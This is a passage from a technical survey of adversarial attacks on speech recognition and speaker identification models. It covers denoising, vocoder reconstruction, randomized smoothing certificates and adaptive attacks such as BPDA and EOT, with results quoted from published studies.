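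S_m is a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency is in each short window, and N is the number of cells in the grid. The first term is the overall error relative to the strength of the speech, so loud sounds dominate it. The second term compares logarithms, so errors in quiet cells count too. Suppose a perturbation adds 0.1 to a loud cell of strength 10 and to a quiet cell of strength 0.1. The logarithm changes by 0.01 in the loud cell and by 0.69 in the quiet one. Much of a faint perturbation's effect shows up in quiet cells, so without the second term the loss would penalise the denoiser very little for leaving the perturbation in. The sum runs over several window lengths because short windows show more exactly when a sound occurs and long ones show its pitch more exactly.

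With a little added noise (σ = 0.001), the denoiser reduced WER to 5.9% under seven rounds of PGD at ε = 0.001, even though the attacker could compute gradients through it. Adversarial fine-tuning with the same noise achieved the same WER. Under 500 rounds at ε = 0.01, the denoiser was almost useless, with a WER of 94.1% compared with 68.8% for the fine-tuned recogniser.

Paired training also removes one of the main arguments for denoising, because the defender needs access to the attack. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* calls such a defender "semi-informed". Sreeram and colleagues avoided this requirement by training on ordinary speech with white or pink noise added. Their denoiser lowered WER under the Kenansville attack at 20 dB from 27.7% to 19.9% and left clean WER almost unchanged at 10.0%.

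### Rebuilding the recording from learned clean speech

Defense-GAN, which comes from image research, needs no pairs. A generator network G learns to turn a list of random numbers z into realistic speech, while a second network learns to tell its output from real examples. After training on clean speech alone, G can produce speech-like patterns and little else. To clean a recording x, the defender looks for the numbers that come closest to reproducing it and passes on the reproduction:

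$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2, \qquad x^* = G(z^*)$$

Anything that G can't produce is lost, which ideally includes the perturbation but also includes real speech that G never learned to imitate. Joshi and colleagues applied the method in 2021 to spectrograms in blocks of 80 frames, and the results were too smooth. They therefore averaged each rebuilt spectrogram with the original, which also restored part of the perturbation. With equal weights, clean accuracy was 95.9%, and accuracy under CW rose from 1.4% to 60.9%. Under PGD at ε = 0.001, it reached only 23.6%. Giving the rebuilt version three-quarters of the weight cut clean accuracy to 72%. The search for z is also slow, since it takes many steps from several random starting points for every block.

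A variational autoencoder replaces the search with a second network. An encoder turns the spectrogram into a range of plausible values for z, the program draws one at random, and a decoder rebuilds the spectrogram from it. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log P(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,P(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the encoder for every bit of information about x that it puts into z. A detail is worth including only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds, and a perturbation of a thousandth barely affects the reconstruction. Joshi and colleagues strengthened this effect by feeding the encoder noisy speech and training the decoder to output the clean version. However, the autoencoder lowered clean accuracy by about ten points until they fine-tuned the speaker identifier on its output,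 which meant the defence no longer left the speech model unchanged.

A vocoder is a program that turns a spectrogram into a waveform, and text-to-speech systems use one as their last stage. Joshi and colleagues reduced each recording to 80 Mel bands per frame, then used a vocoder called Parallel WaveGAN to rebuild the waveform in a single pass from those bands and fresh random noise. This discards the original phase and the fine differences between neighbouring frequencies. A vocoder trained on thousands of speakers in varied conditions protected better than one trained on a small studio collection. It barely reduced accuracy on clean recordings, so the identifier needed no fine-tuning.

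It is not obvious why this should work, because the speaker identifier also begins by reducing the recording to 80 Mel bands. A perturbation that fools it must already be present in those bands, so the vocoder receives it too. Hussain and colleagues noticed the same problem with recognisers. They explain that reconstruction is inexact, so the rebuilt waveform gives different Mel values from the input. If so, part of the protection comes from the vocoder's errors rather than from what it has learned about speech. A later finding in Joshi and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the vocoder kept accuracy above 99% when the attacker only approximated its gradients, but accuracy was below 1% when the attacker computed them exactly.

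Newer work mostly uses neural codecs and diffusion models. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) compares its method with two diffusion models, one trained on genuine speech and one on attacked speech, so researchers have still not settled which kind of speech a denoiser should be trained on.

### Cleaning for listeners and cleaning for models

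Most speech denoisers are designed to make recordings pleasant and clear for people, and such a denoiser can make a recogniser less accurate. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested MetricGAN+, a denoiser trained to maximise scores that predict human judgements of quality and intelligibility. They ran 500 mock medical consultations through four modern recognisers, both without added noise and under nine conditions that varied the type and level of ordinary noise. Denoising increased the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. With hospital background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%.

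The study weakens the idea that a developer can put any good denoiser in front of any recogniser, but it includes only one denoiser and no attacks, so it doesn't show that cleaning fails as a defence. Modern recognisers have learned to cope with noise by training on huge datasets, and those datasets may not include the distortions that a denoiser leaves behind. Sreeram and colleagues got better results with a listener-based loss, which lowered WER from 21.7% to 19.9% in the Kenansville test at 20 dB, but they used an older recogniser.

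Human and machine hearing are still related. In a listening experiment reported in *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found that modern recognisers matched people's errors on denoised speech more closely than simpler ones did. They also warn that a recogniser that fills gaps from context can hide damage to the sound. A low WER after denoising is therefore weak evidence that the denoiser restored the recording.

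For a defence, the sound matters less than the model's response to it. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) made this point for images. A denoiser can remove most of a perturbation and still fail, because the target network amplifies the little that remains from layer to layer. The paper therefore trains the denoiser to minimise

$$\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

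where f_l is the response of the target network at layer l, which may be its final output. Leftover error now matters in proportion to its effect on the model. The price is that training needs access to that model, and nothing guarantees that the denoiser will suit a different one.

### The denoiser as a target

A neural denoiser has gradients that an attacker can use against it. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, used PGD to make the output of four open-source denoisers as unintelligible as possible. They kept the perturbation 12 dB below the level at which the speech should mask it. The attack worked even on almost noiseless speech. Fifteen audio researchers took part in a listening test that covered three of the denoisers. They understood almost nothing of the attacked output, but they told attacked inputs from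 clean ones only 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Demucs, one of the four denoisers, has the same design as the one that Sreeram and colleagues used as a defence.

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to make the denoiser output a different sentence, which is a harder goal. They trained three denoisers with the same underlying network on the same 86 hours of speech. One predicts the clean spectrogram directly, one predicts a mask, and one is a diffusion model, which starts from a very noisy version of the recording and denoises it in 25 steps. For each of 100 pairs of recordings, they used 150 rounds of PGD to push the denoiser's output for one recording towards the speech in the other. The attacker knew everything about the denoiser, and the perturbation had limited total energy and could exceed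 the masking threshold by up to 20 dB.

Five versions of Whisper then transcribed the output. Makarov and colleagues measured WER against the attacker's sentence, so a low figure means the attack succeeded. WER was 20% for the direct denoiser, 23% for the mask and 80% for the diffusion model. The perturbations were substantial, at about 13 dB below the noisy input for the first two and 8 dB below it for the diffusion model. When the perturbation could not exceed the masking threshold, the attack on the direct denoiser failed, with a WER of 137%.

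The diffusion model resisted partly because it draws new random noise at every step, so a perturbation that produces the attacker's sentence with one set of draws may fail with the next. Makarov and colleagues removed all limits on the perturbation and compared the normal model with one whose noise they had frozen. Freezing the noise lowered WER against the attacker's sentence from 47% to 27%, so the randomness did help. It can't be the whole explanation, because the direct denoiser's WER without limits was 2%. A version of the diffusion model trained with a higher maximum noise level was easier to steer (28%), and one with a lower level was harder (69%). An attacker who averaged the gradient over many noise draws in each round might also achieve a lower WER than these figures.

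It is less clear whether such attacks would convince a person. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, which seemed successful by automatic scores, but the target sentence was barely audible. Makarov and colleagues used only automatic scores.

The limits of these attacks partly support denoising as a defence. Schwarzer and colleagues found that perturbations made for one denoiser had little effect on another, and transferred poorly even between versions of Demucs. They suggest switching between denoisers at random, which takes far fewer resources than switching between speech models. But when a recogniser follows the denoiser, an attacker doesn't need to replace a whole sentence or make it unintelligible to people. The denoised speech can sound normal as long as enough of the perturbation remains to mislead the recogniser.

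## The case for adding random noise

Noise addition covers the perturbation in a recording with random noise that the attacker can't predict, whereas a denoiser tries to remove the perturbation. The defender needs no attacked recordings and no second network. Generating noise takes almost no time, while adversarial training runs an attack on every batch. The defender also assumes nothing about how the attacker found the perturbation, so the defence applies equally to PGD and to attacks not yet invented. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, add that noise works in principle with any model, because it changes only the input.

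Noise is also the only one of the three defences with a proof of robustness. Such a proof matters because many proposed defences stopped the known attacks and then failed against a stronger one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that when a model answers by a suitable vote over noisy copies of the input, no perturbation below a size the defender can calculate will change the answer. However, the proof covers only one of the four practices that speech papers describe as noise defences.

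### Four practices that share a name

A developer can add noise only during training, with fresh noise for every batch. The finished model then processes recordings without added noise, so it runs at its normal speed and always gives the same output for the same recording.

Another option is to add noise once to each incoming recording and run the model on that single copy. This requires generating only one random number per audio sample. However, the output varies from run to run, and an unlucky draw of noise can cause an error even without an attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) calls this method randomized smoothing, although it doesn't take a vote across several noisy copies.

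Voting removes most of the randomness that the noise adds to the output. The system runs the model on, say, 100 noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues' version abstains when that answer's lead could be due to chance. On one set of images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who can't change the winning answer may still produce a near-tie and force the system to abstain.

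A certified vote also calculates how large a perturbation must be to change the answer. This requires a precise estimate of the vote shares, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary vote over 100 copies.

Any defence that adds noise at inference works better if the model was also trained with noise, because the noise moves a recording far from the original. This distance is usually measured with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared sample changes. For one second of audio at 16 kHz, noise with σ = 0.01 has an L2 norm of about 0.01 × √16,000 = 1.26, while a perturbation that changes every sample by 0.001 has a norm of 0.126. The noisy copies are therefore ten times further from the original than the attacked recording is, and a model trained only on clean speech has had no similar examples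 in its training data.

### The guarantee and why it holds

Let A be the answer that the model returns most often on noisy copies of a recording x, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote still returns A for x + δ whenever the L2 norm of δ is smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

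The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. The certified radius R grows with the noise level and with the top output's lead over the runner-up.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies with the same shape, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. The defender knows only that the model answers A on a share p_A of the cloud around x. In the worst case, those A answers are all at points that are common around x and rare around x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics identifies these points. For Gaussian noise, they fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

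Measured from x in the direction of δ, the boundary is at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A), because a share p_A of the cloud must fall short of it. The centre of the attacked cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of A answers in the attacked cloud is therefore at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ converts a position back into a probability. The same reasoning limits B's share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A is certain to win as long as its minimum share exceeds B's maximum, and solving that inequality for ‖δ‖ gives R.

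This argument holds for any model design and however the attacker chose δ. The radius is also the largest that anyone could prove from the vote shares alone, since for any larger δ some model with the same shares would change its answer. But the proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a vote that is wrong on the clean recording stays wrong within the radius.

The formula also shows why using a single noisy copy is not a certified defence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of noisy copies of a clean recording. At the edge of the certified radius, it is only guaranteed to be right on at least half the noisy copies of the attacked recording. A vote over many copies can still give the correct answer there, but a system that uses one copy may be wrong half the time.

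The defender can only estimate the vote shares, so the guarantee has a small chance of failure, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. Having to estimate them also limits the radius. If all 100 copies agree, the defender can be confident only that p_A is above 93%, which certifies a radius of 1.5σ. By the same calculation, 10,000 unanimous copies certify 3.2σ and 100,000 certify 3.8σ, so a thousand times more computation makes the radius only about two and a half times larger.

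### What the radius means for a recording

Suppose σ = 0.01, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then

$$R = \frac{0.01}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.0128$$

If the change is spread evenly over the 16,000 samples of a one-second recording, a radius of 0.0128 covers a change of 0.0128/√16,000, or about 0.0001, per sample. That is roughly three steps of a 16-bit recording and a tenth of the ε = 0.001 used in many of the attacks described earlier. In a ten-second recording, the same radius covers only 0.00003 per sample, or one step. If the attacker changes only 160 samples, a hundredth of a second, the radius covers a change of 0.001 to each.

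Covering ε = 0.001 at every sample of a one-second clip requires a radius of 0.126. With the same vote shares, σ would have to be about 0.1, and the noise would have twice the amplitude of speech at a root-mean-square level of 0.05. Żelasko and colleagues found that noise at σ = 0.1 raised the WER of both their recognisers to at least 70% without any attack. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same result, σ would have to be 0.033, which leaves that speech less than 4 dB above the noise. A useful certificate against ordinary attacks on speech recognisers is therefore not achievable unless recognisers become much more accurate on noisy speech.

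The prospects are better for speaker identification, which tolerates more noise. At σ = 0.2, the level that protected the speaker identifier in Joshi and colleagues' 2021 comparison, 90% agreement would certify a change of 0.002 at every sample of a one-second clip. Longer recordings lower the change allowed per sample, but they don't necessarily weaken the certificate for this task, because they also give the model more evidence about the speaker, which can raise p_A. A speech recogniser benefits less from longer recordings because they also contain more words to get wrong.

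### Where the protection comes from

The interpretation that loud noise drowns out a quiet perturbation, which Cohen and colleagues mention, can't fully explain why adding noise helps. In the linear model from earlier, the attack's shift of 0.16 remains in every noisy copy, and noise with σ = 0.01 typically adds or subtracts only 0.013. Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that smoothing a linear classifier with two possible answers leaves all its answers unchanged, whatever the noise level.

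Any benefit must therefore come from the irregular boundaries between a real network's answers. Suppose most recordings near x produce the right answer, but a thin pocket of wrong answers lies close by. PGD can find the pocket by following the gradient. Noisy copies of the attacked recording scatter in random directions, ten times further than the attack moved it, and most miss the pocket. If the wrong answers instead fill a broad region with a nearly flat boundary, about as many copies land inside it as the linear model predicts, and the vote returns the wrong answer.

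This picture also explains the effect of adding noise during training. Training on noisy copies teaches the model to give the right output across the whole cloud, which should shrink any pockets that take up much of it. It does much less to remove pockets so thin that random noise rarely lands in them, which are the ones adversarial training searches for.

### Certificates for commands and speakers

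Keyword spotting, where a model recognises one of a few short commands, is easy to certify because it has a fixed list of answers and short recordings. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified a model with 12 possible answers on 5,074 one-second clips, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They varied the noise level, σ, by a factor of eight, and at every level the majority vote over the copies was correct with a certified radius above zero on about 92% of clips. The median radius was always 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 copies can certify, so on a typical clip all the copies agreed.

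Even at the loudest noise level, the median certificate covered only perturbations at least 66 dB below the speech. The example attack from earlier, with ε = 0.001 on speech at a level of 0.05, was 34 dB below the speech, with about 40 times the amplitude of the loudest perturbation covered. But accuracy hardly changed as the noise grew, and even the loudest noise was 34 dB below the speech, so the small radii may reflect cautious settings more than a limit of the method.

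Park and colleagues are mainly concerned that two certificates with the same radius can mean different things. They scaled all speech to a root-mean-square level of 1, so their σ = 0.02 is as loud relative to the speech as σ = 0.001 would be at a level of 0.05. A certificate also applies only to the numbers that received the noise. If the defender adds noise to the Mel bands computed from a recording, the guarantee covers changes to those bands and gives no comparable radius for the waveform. An apparently minor processing step can also change the system being certified. Clipping the noisy recording to between -1 and 1 lowered certified accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1%, which is unsurprising because speech at a level of 1 often exceeds those limits.

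Speaker identification is harder because the list of speakers grows whenever someone enrols. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, avoid a fixed list by smoothing the vector that represents a voice. They average the vectors of many noisy copies to obtain g(x), then find the two enrolled speakers whose vectors, c₁ and c₂, are closest to it. The certified radius is

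$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\varphi), \qquad \varphi = \frac{\langle g(x),\, c_1 - c_2\rangle}{2\,\|c_1 - c_2\|} + \frac{1}{2}$$

φ replaces the winner's vote share. It equals one half when the recording is equally close to both speakers and increases as g(x) moves towards c₁. The enrolled vectors all have length 1, so if g(x) matched c₁ and the two speakers' vectors were at right angles, φ would be 0.85 and R would be about 1.05σ. A unanimous vote can certify a radius three times as large. Korzh and colleagues also found that voting gave larger radii, but voting needs a classifier trained for a fixed set of speakers.

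They tested two existing networks on three-second clips, with 1,118 enrolled speakers, five recordings per speaker and noise of σ = 0.01. Smoothing raised the EER from 0.34% to 0.89% for one network and from 1.17% to 1.40% for the other. The certified radii reached only a few thousandths. Spread evenly over three seconds, a radius of 0.004 allows each sample to change by 0.00002, which is less than one step of a 16-bit recording. The calculation took about 120 seconds for the more accurate network and 30 for the other.

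The systems may still hold up beyond these small radii. Under PGD, both the smoothed and the unsmoothed versions of one network were considerably more accurate than the certificates guaranteed. Korzh and colleagues caution that a stronger attack might narrow the gap. Even so, the result makes the certificate less impressive, because it mostly covers perturbations so small that PGD fails even against the undefended network.

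The guarantee is also narrower than a bank or phone company would want. Each certificate covers one recording, so the same speaker's next recording needs its own. The guarantee doesn't cover verification, because the proof relies on comparing the two closest enrolled speakers, while verification compares one speaker's score with a threshold. It also doesn't cover synthetic voices, because they are new recordings rather than small changes to an existing one.

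### A certificate for word errors

Voting over whole transcripts rarely works, because there are too many possible sentences. Olivier and Raj report that with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore align the transcripts and vote word by word.

Their certificate turns transcription into a yes-or-no question: is the transcript of a noisy copy close enough to a reference sentence s? Choose a limit k on the WER measured against s. If

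$$P\big[\text{WER}(f(x+\eta),\, s) < k\big] \ge p > 0.5$$

where f is the recogniser and η is the random noise, then for every perturbation with an L2 norm below R,

$$P\big[\text{WER}(f(x+\delta+\eta),\, s) < k\big] > 0.5, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is Cohen and colleagues' result applied to two classes, "close enough" and "not close enough". If 95% of noisy copies at σ = 0.01 have a WER below 25% against s, then R is about 0.0164, and no perturbation smaller than R can reduce that share to 50% or less.

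In practice, the sentence s is the system's own voted transcript, which may differ from what the speaker said. The certificate therefore limits how much an attack can change the output, but the original errors remain. A low WER can also hide a serious change. "Do not transfer the money" and "do transfer the money" differ by one word in five, so a limit of 25% would permit the difference. The guarantee also applies only to the transcript of one random copy, not to the word-by-word vote that produces the final output.

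Olivier and Raj did not compute certificates for their large recognisers because each sentence would need tens of thousands of runs. If each run takes a twentieth of a second, 100,000 runs take 83 minutes. Faster hardware shortens this time but doesn't enlarge the certified radius.

### How noise performs without a certificate

Most noise defences for speech recognition have to rely on experimental results. Żelasko and colleagues compared adding noise during training, during use and during both, on two recognisers trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. DeepSpeech 2 outputs letters frame by frame, while Espresso is a transformer that generates one token at a time. During use, they added a single random sample of noise with σ = 0.01 to each recording. During training, they varied σ at random between 0 and 0.3. They attacked 100 recordings with FGSM, seven rounds of PGD and Qin and colleagues'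 inaudible targeted attack. The table gives WER in per cent. The last column measures WER against the attacker's phrase, so higher figures there are better for the defender.

| Recogniser and noise | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | Attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, none | 10.9 | 46.4 | 97.5 | 77.9 | 5.1 |
| In use | 20.9 | 31.3 | 90.6 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
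| In training | 13.2 | 30.1 | 87.5 | 69.5 | 82.6 |
| Both | 14.7 | 32.3 | 85.6 | 69.1 | 86.7 |
| Espresso, none | 4.4 | 7.9 | 22.6 | 65.3 | 4.0 |
| In use | 11.9 | 11.7 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 24.7 |
| In training | 5.6 | 6.1 | 18.1 | 25.4 | 12.6 |
| Both | 5.6 | 6.6 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 26.4 |

Adding noise at inference was a poor defence on its own. It nearly doubled DeepSpeech 2's clean WER, and Espresso performed worse under PGD with it than with no defence. At ε = 0.001, the noise alone caused Espresso more errors than the attack alone. Adding noise during training gave similar or better protection against PGD and raised clean WER much less. After that training, adding noise at inference as well did not further reduce Espresso's accuracy on clean speech. Żelasko and colleagues concluded that noise is mostly useful in training, and that its benefit there is limited.

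Adding noise was better at blocking the attacker's phrase than at preserving the speaker's words. On DeepSpeech 2, it largely prevented the targeted attack from producing the chosen sentence, but WER against the true words stayed at 97% or more. On Espresso, the attack still produced most of its phrase. Against FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.1, every version on both recognisers had a WER of at least 80%.

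Some of these figures may be unreliable. Espresso did worse under FGSM than under PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Without label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfident answers, its WER under PGD at ε = 0.01 rose from 22.6% to 58.6%. The low PGD figures may therefore be the result of misleading gradients. An attacker who knew of the defence would also average gradients over the random noise, which these attacks did not do. Training with noise raised DeepSpeech 2's WER under PGD at the smallest perturbation, ε = 0.0001, from 15.2% to 22.4%. Much of the training noise was louder than ordinary speech, so a narrower range might have worked better.

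Speech denoisers, which can themselves be attacked, show a similar trade-off. Schwarzer and colleagues found that random noise protected denoisers reasonably well, but only when the noise was loud enough to damage their normal performance.

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, asked whether the everyday noise that developers already use in training also helps against attacks, which could save some of the computation that adversarial training needs. They trained four recogniser designs on 100 hours of speech in three ways: without changes, with the speed varied by up to 5%, and with varied speed, background sounds and echo. These changes were applied only during training and did not include the Gaussian noise used in the smoothing proof.

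The four designs were a recogniser built on the pre-trained network wav2vec, two sequence-to-sequence models with different vocabularies and language models, and a transformer. Pizzi and colleagues ran 300 targeted CW attacks on each version, with full access to the model and up to 3,000 rounds per attack. The table shows how often the attacker obtained the exact phrase and the average SNR of the perturbation, calculated over short segments. A lower SNR means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

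| Recogniser | Success (%): no changes | Speed | Speed, noise, echo | SNR (dB): no changes | Speed | Speed, noise, echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 18.3 |
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.9 | 27.2 | 27.6 |

Pizzi and colleagues recommend adding noise during training as standard practice. The results support this modest recommendation, since the noise never made a recogniser much easier to attack. Robustness improved most clearly in the sequence-to-sequence models, where the attacker needed a perturbation about 3 dB louder, or roughly 1.4 times the amplitude. These models also improved the most on ordinary noisy speech, with word error rate falling from 19.5% to 11.5% for one and from 21.1% to 14.4% for the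 other.

The method is a poor replacement for adversarial training, however, because the attacker still succeeded at least 74% of the time on every design. On wav2vec, varying the speed made the attacker use a noticeably louder perturbation, but adding noise and echo removed that benefit, which suggests that some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs. The choice of recogniser mattered far more than the noise. Without any changes to the training data, the SNR of a successful attack differed by almost 20 dB between the transformer and the first sequence-to-sequence model.

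## What survives when the attacker knows the defence

Adaptive attacks are the hardest test of a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires the attacker to design these attacks after the defender has fixed every detail. The attacker may know how a defence generates its noise, but not the noise it will add next.

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, so its accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. How close that limit is to the true value depends on the quality of the attack, which for most attacks on speech models means the quality of the gradients.

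### How a defence can hide its gradients

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can obscure the gradients PGD relies on without making the model more robust.

Some processing stages have no useful gradient. Rounding a recording's samples, for example, gives the same output until a sample changes enough to round to a different level. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives PGD no direction for changing the recording.

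With random noise, the gradient for one noise draw may be a poor guide to the next. Long computations can also make the gradient vanish or explode. In Joshi and colleagues' 2021 experiments, Defense-GAN searched for the best reconstruction in 300 steps. If each step shrank the gradient by a tenth, about 2 parts in 100 trillion would remain.

In all these cases, perturbations that fool the model may still lie within the limit. PGD just fails to find them.

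### Replacing a missing gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) supplies a stand-in gradient for a stage that has none. Let g be the cleaning stage and L the loss of the speech model behind it. BPDA in its simplest form uses

$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) \approx \nabla_u L(u, y)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The exact calculation would also include the derivative of g, but the attacker leaves it out because a good cleaning stage barely changes the recording, so g(x) is close to x. In each round, the attacker runs the recording through the real defence, computes the model's gradient at the cleaned version and applies that gradient to the original recording. In the rounding example, the attacker can push a sample towards the next level even though the rounded value won't change until the sample gets there.

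BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. The attacker still has to run the real defence in the forward direction. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both directions made the attack much weaker or useless.

The stand-in can be any smooth function that resembles the cleaning stage. An attacker who has the weights of a neural denoiser usually doesn't need one, because they can compute the exact gradient.

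### Averaging over the noise

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker draws the defence's noise n times, computes a gradient for each draw and follows the average:

$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(x+\eta, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(x+\eta_i, y)$$

Suppose the gradient for one audio sample has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 across noise draws. If it is normally distributed, a single draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time, compared with 92% for an average over 50 draws.

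In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked an image defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. They reduced its accuracy to 35% using only a stand-in gradient, and to 15% when they also averaged the gradients over 40 random deletions in every round. They recommend averaging gradients within one attack, because averaging the perturbations from many failed attacks is unlikely to produce one that works.

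If the defence draws new noise in each round, PGD averages over the noise a little anyway. But a seven-round attack uses only seven draws, and its early steps rely on the first few.

### Recognising an attack that has failed

Several simple comparisons can show when a defence hides gradients. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without. Accuracy should fall as the perturbation limit ε grows and reach zero without a limit, since the attacker could then replace the whole recording. Random guessing within the limit shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses.

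Żelasko and colleagues' transformer recogniser failed one of these checks when it made far more errors under FGSM than under PGD. Passing every check is weaker evidence than failing one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat passing as sufficient, although the checks don't catch every case. Popovic and colleagues are particularly concerned with defences that inject noise, which often owe most of their apparent robustness to hidden gradients.

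### The record of earlier defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Their attacks reduced accuracy to zero for a group of transformations that included JPEG compression and coarser rounding of pixel values. Accuracy also fell to zero, from a reported 32.8%, for a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. For PixelDefend, which rebuilds an image using a model of clean images, accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

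Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at the same ε as PixelDefend, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower its accuracy below what Mądry's team had claimed.

Defense-GAN partly withstood attack. Athalye and colleagues found that its generator could produce images that fool the classifier, and a perfect reconstruction would leave such an image unchanged. This finding weakens the idea that a model of clean data can remove anything adversarial. In practice, their attack succeeded only 45% of the time, less than the theory predicted, because the search for a reconstruction is imperfect.

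By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues still weakened all thirteen they studied. One of the thirteen detected attacks on speech recognisers by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. Its developers' adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a sign of a mistake in the attack.

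Their own version of the attack simultaneously pushed the full transcript and three shorter ones, covering a quarter, half and three-quarters of the recording, towards the attacker's phrase. It produced the phrase and evaded detection every time. The median peak change to the recording rose only from 41 to 46 steps on the 16-bit scale, so the defence added almost no protection.

### Three defences on one speaker identifier

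Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested all three defences on the same speaker identifier, using untargeted attacks, most of them adaptive. The test set had 1,283 recordings, averaging just under four seconds, from 40 speakers, half of them women. The network had already been trained on 6,114 other speakers.

For adversarial training, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the network on ten-round PGD examples, with either a fixed ε or a new random ε up to 0.01 at each update. For noise addition, they fine-tuned it on recordings with added noise of σ up to 0.3, then added one draw of noise with σ = 0.2 to each incoming recording. The vocoder rebuilt the waveform from its Mel bands.

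An attacker without the vocoder's weights used BPDA, while one with the weights computed exact gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.001 | 97.2 | 90.3 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial training, ε up to 0.01 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 8.9 | 30.3 |
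| Noise | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 96.9 |
| Vocoder, approximate gradients | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder, exact gradients | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
| Noise then vocoder, approximate | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| Noise then vocoder, exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 | 92.8 |

The vocoder looked like the best defence until the attacker had its exact gradients. The attack can't have caused the small difference in clean accuracy between the two vocoder rows, and Joshi and colleagues don't explain it.

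The approximate results already contained two warning signs. At ε = 0.2, the vocoder kept 92.3% accuracy under PGD but only 77.2% under FGSM, so the one-step attack was more effective than the many-step one. A perturbation with that amplitude is also about 12 dB louder than speech at a level of 0.05, so both attacks should have done far more damage.

BPDA probably failed because the vocoder discards the phase of the sound. The rebuilt speech sounds like the original, but the peaks and troughs of its waveform may not fall in the same places. A gradient step that would raise the loss on the rebuilt waveform may therefore lower the loss when the attacker applies it to the original.

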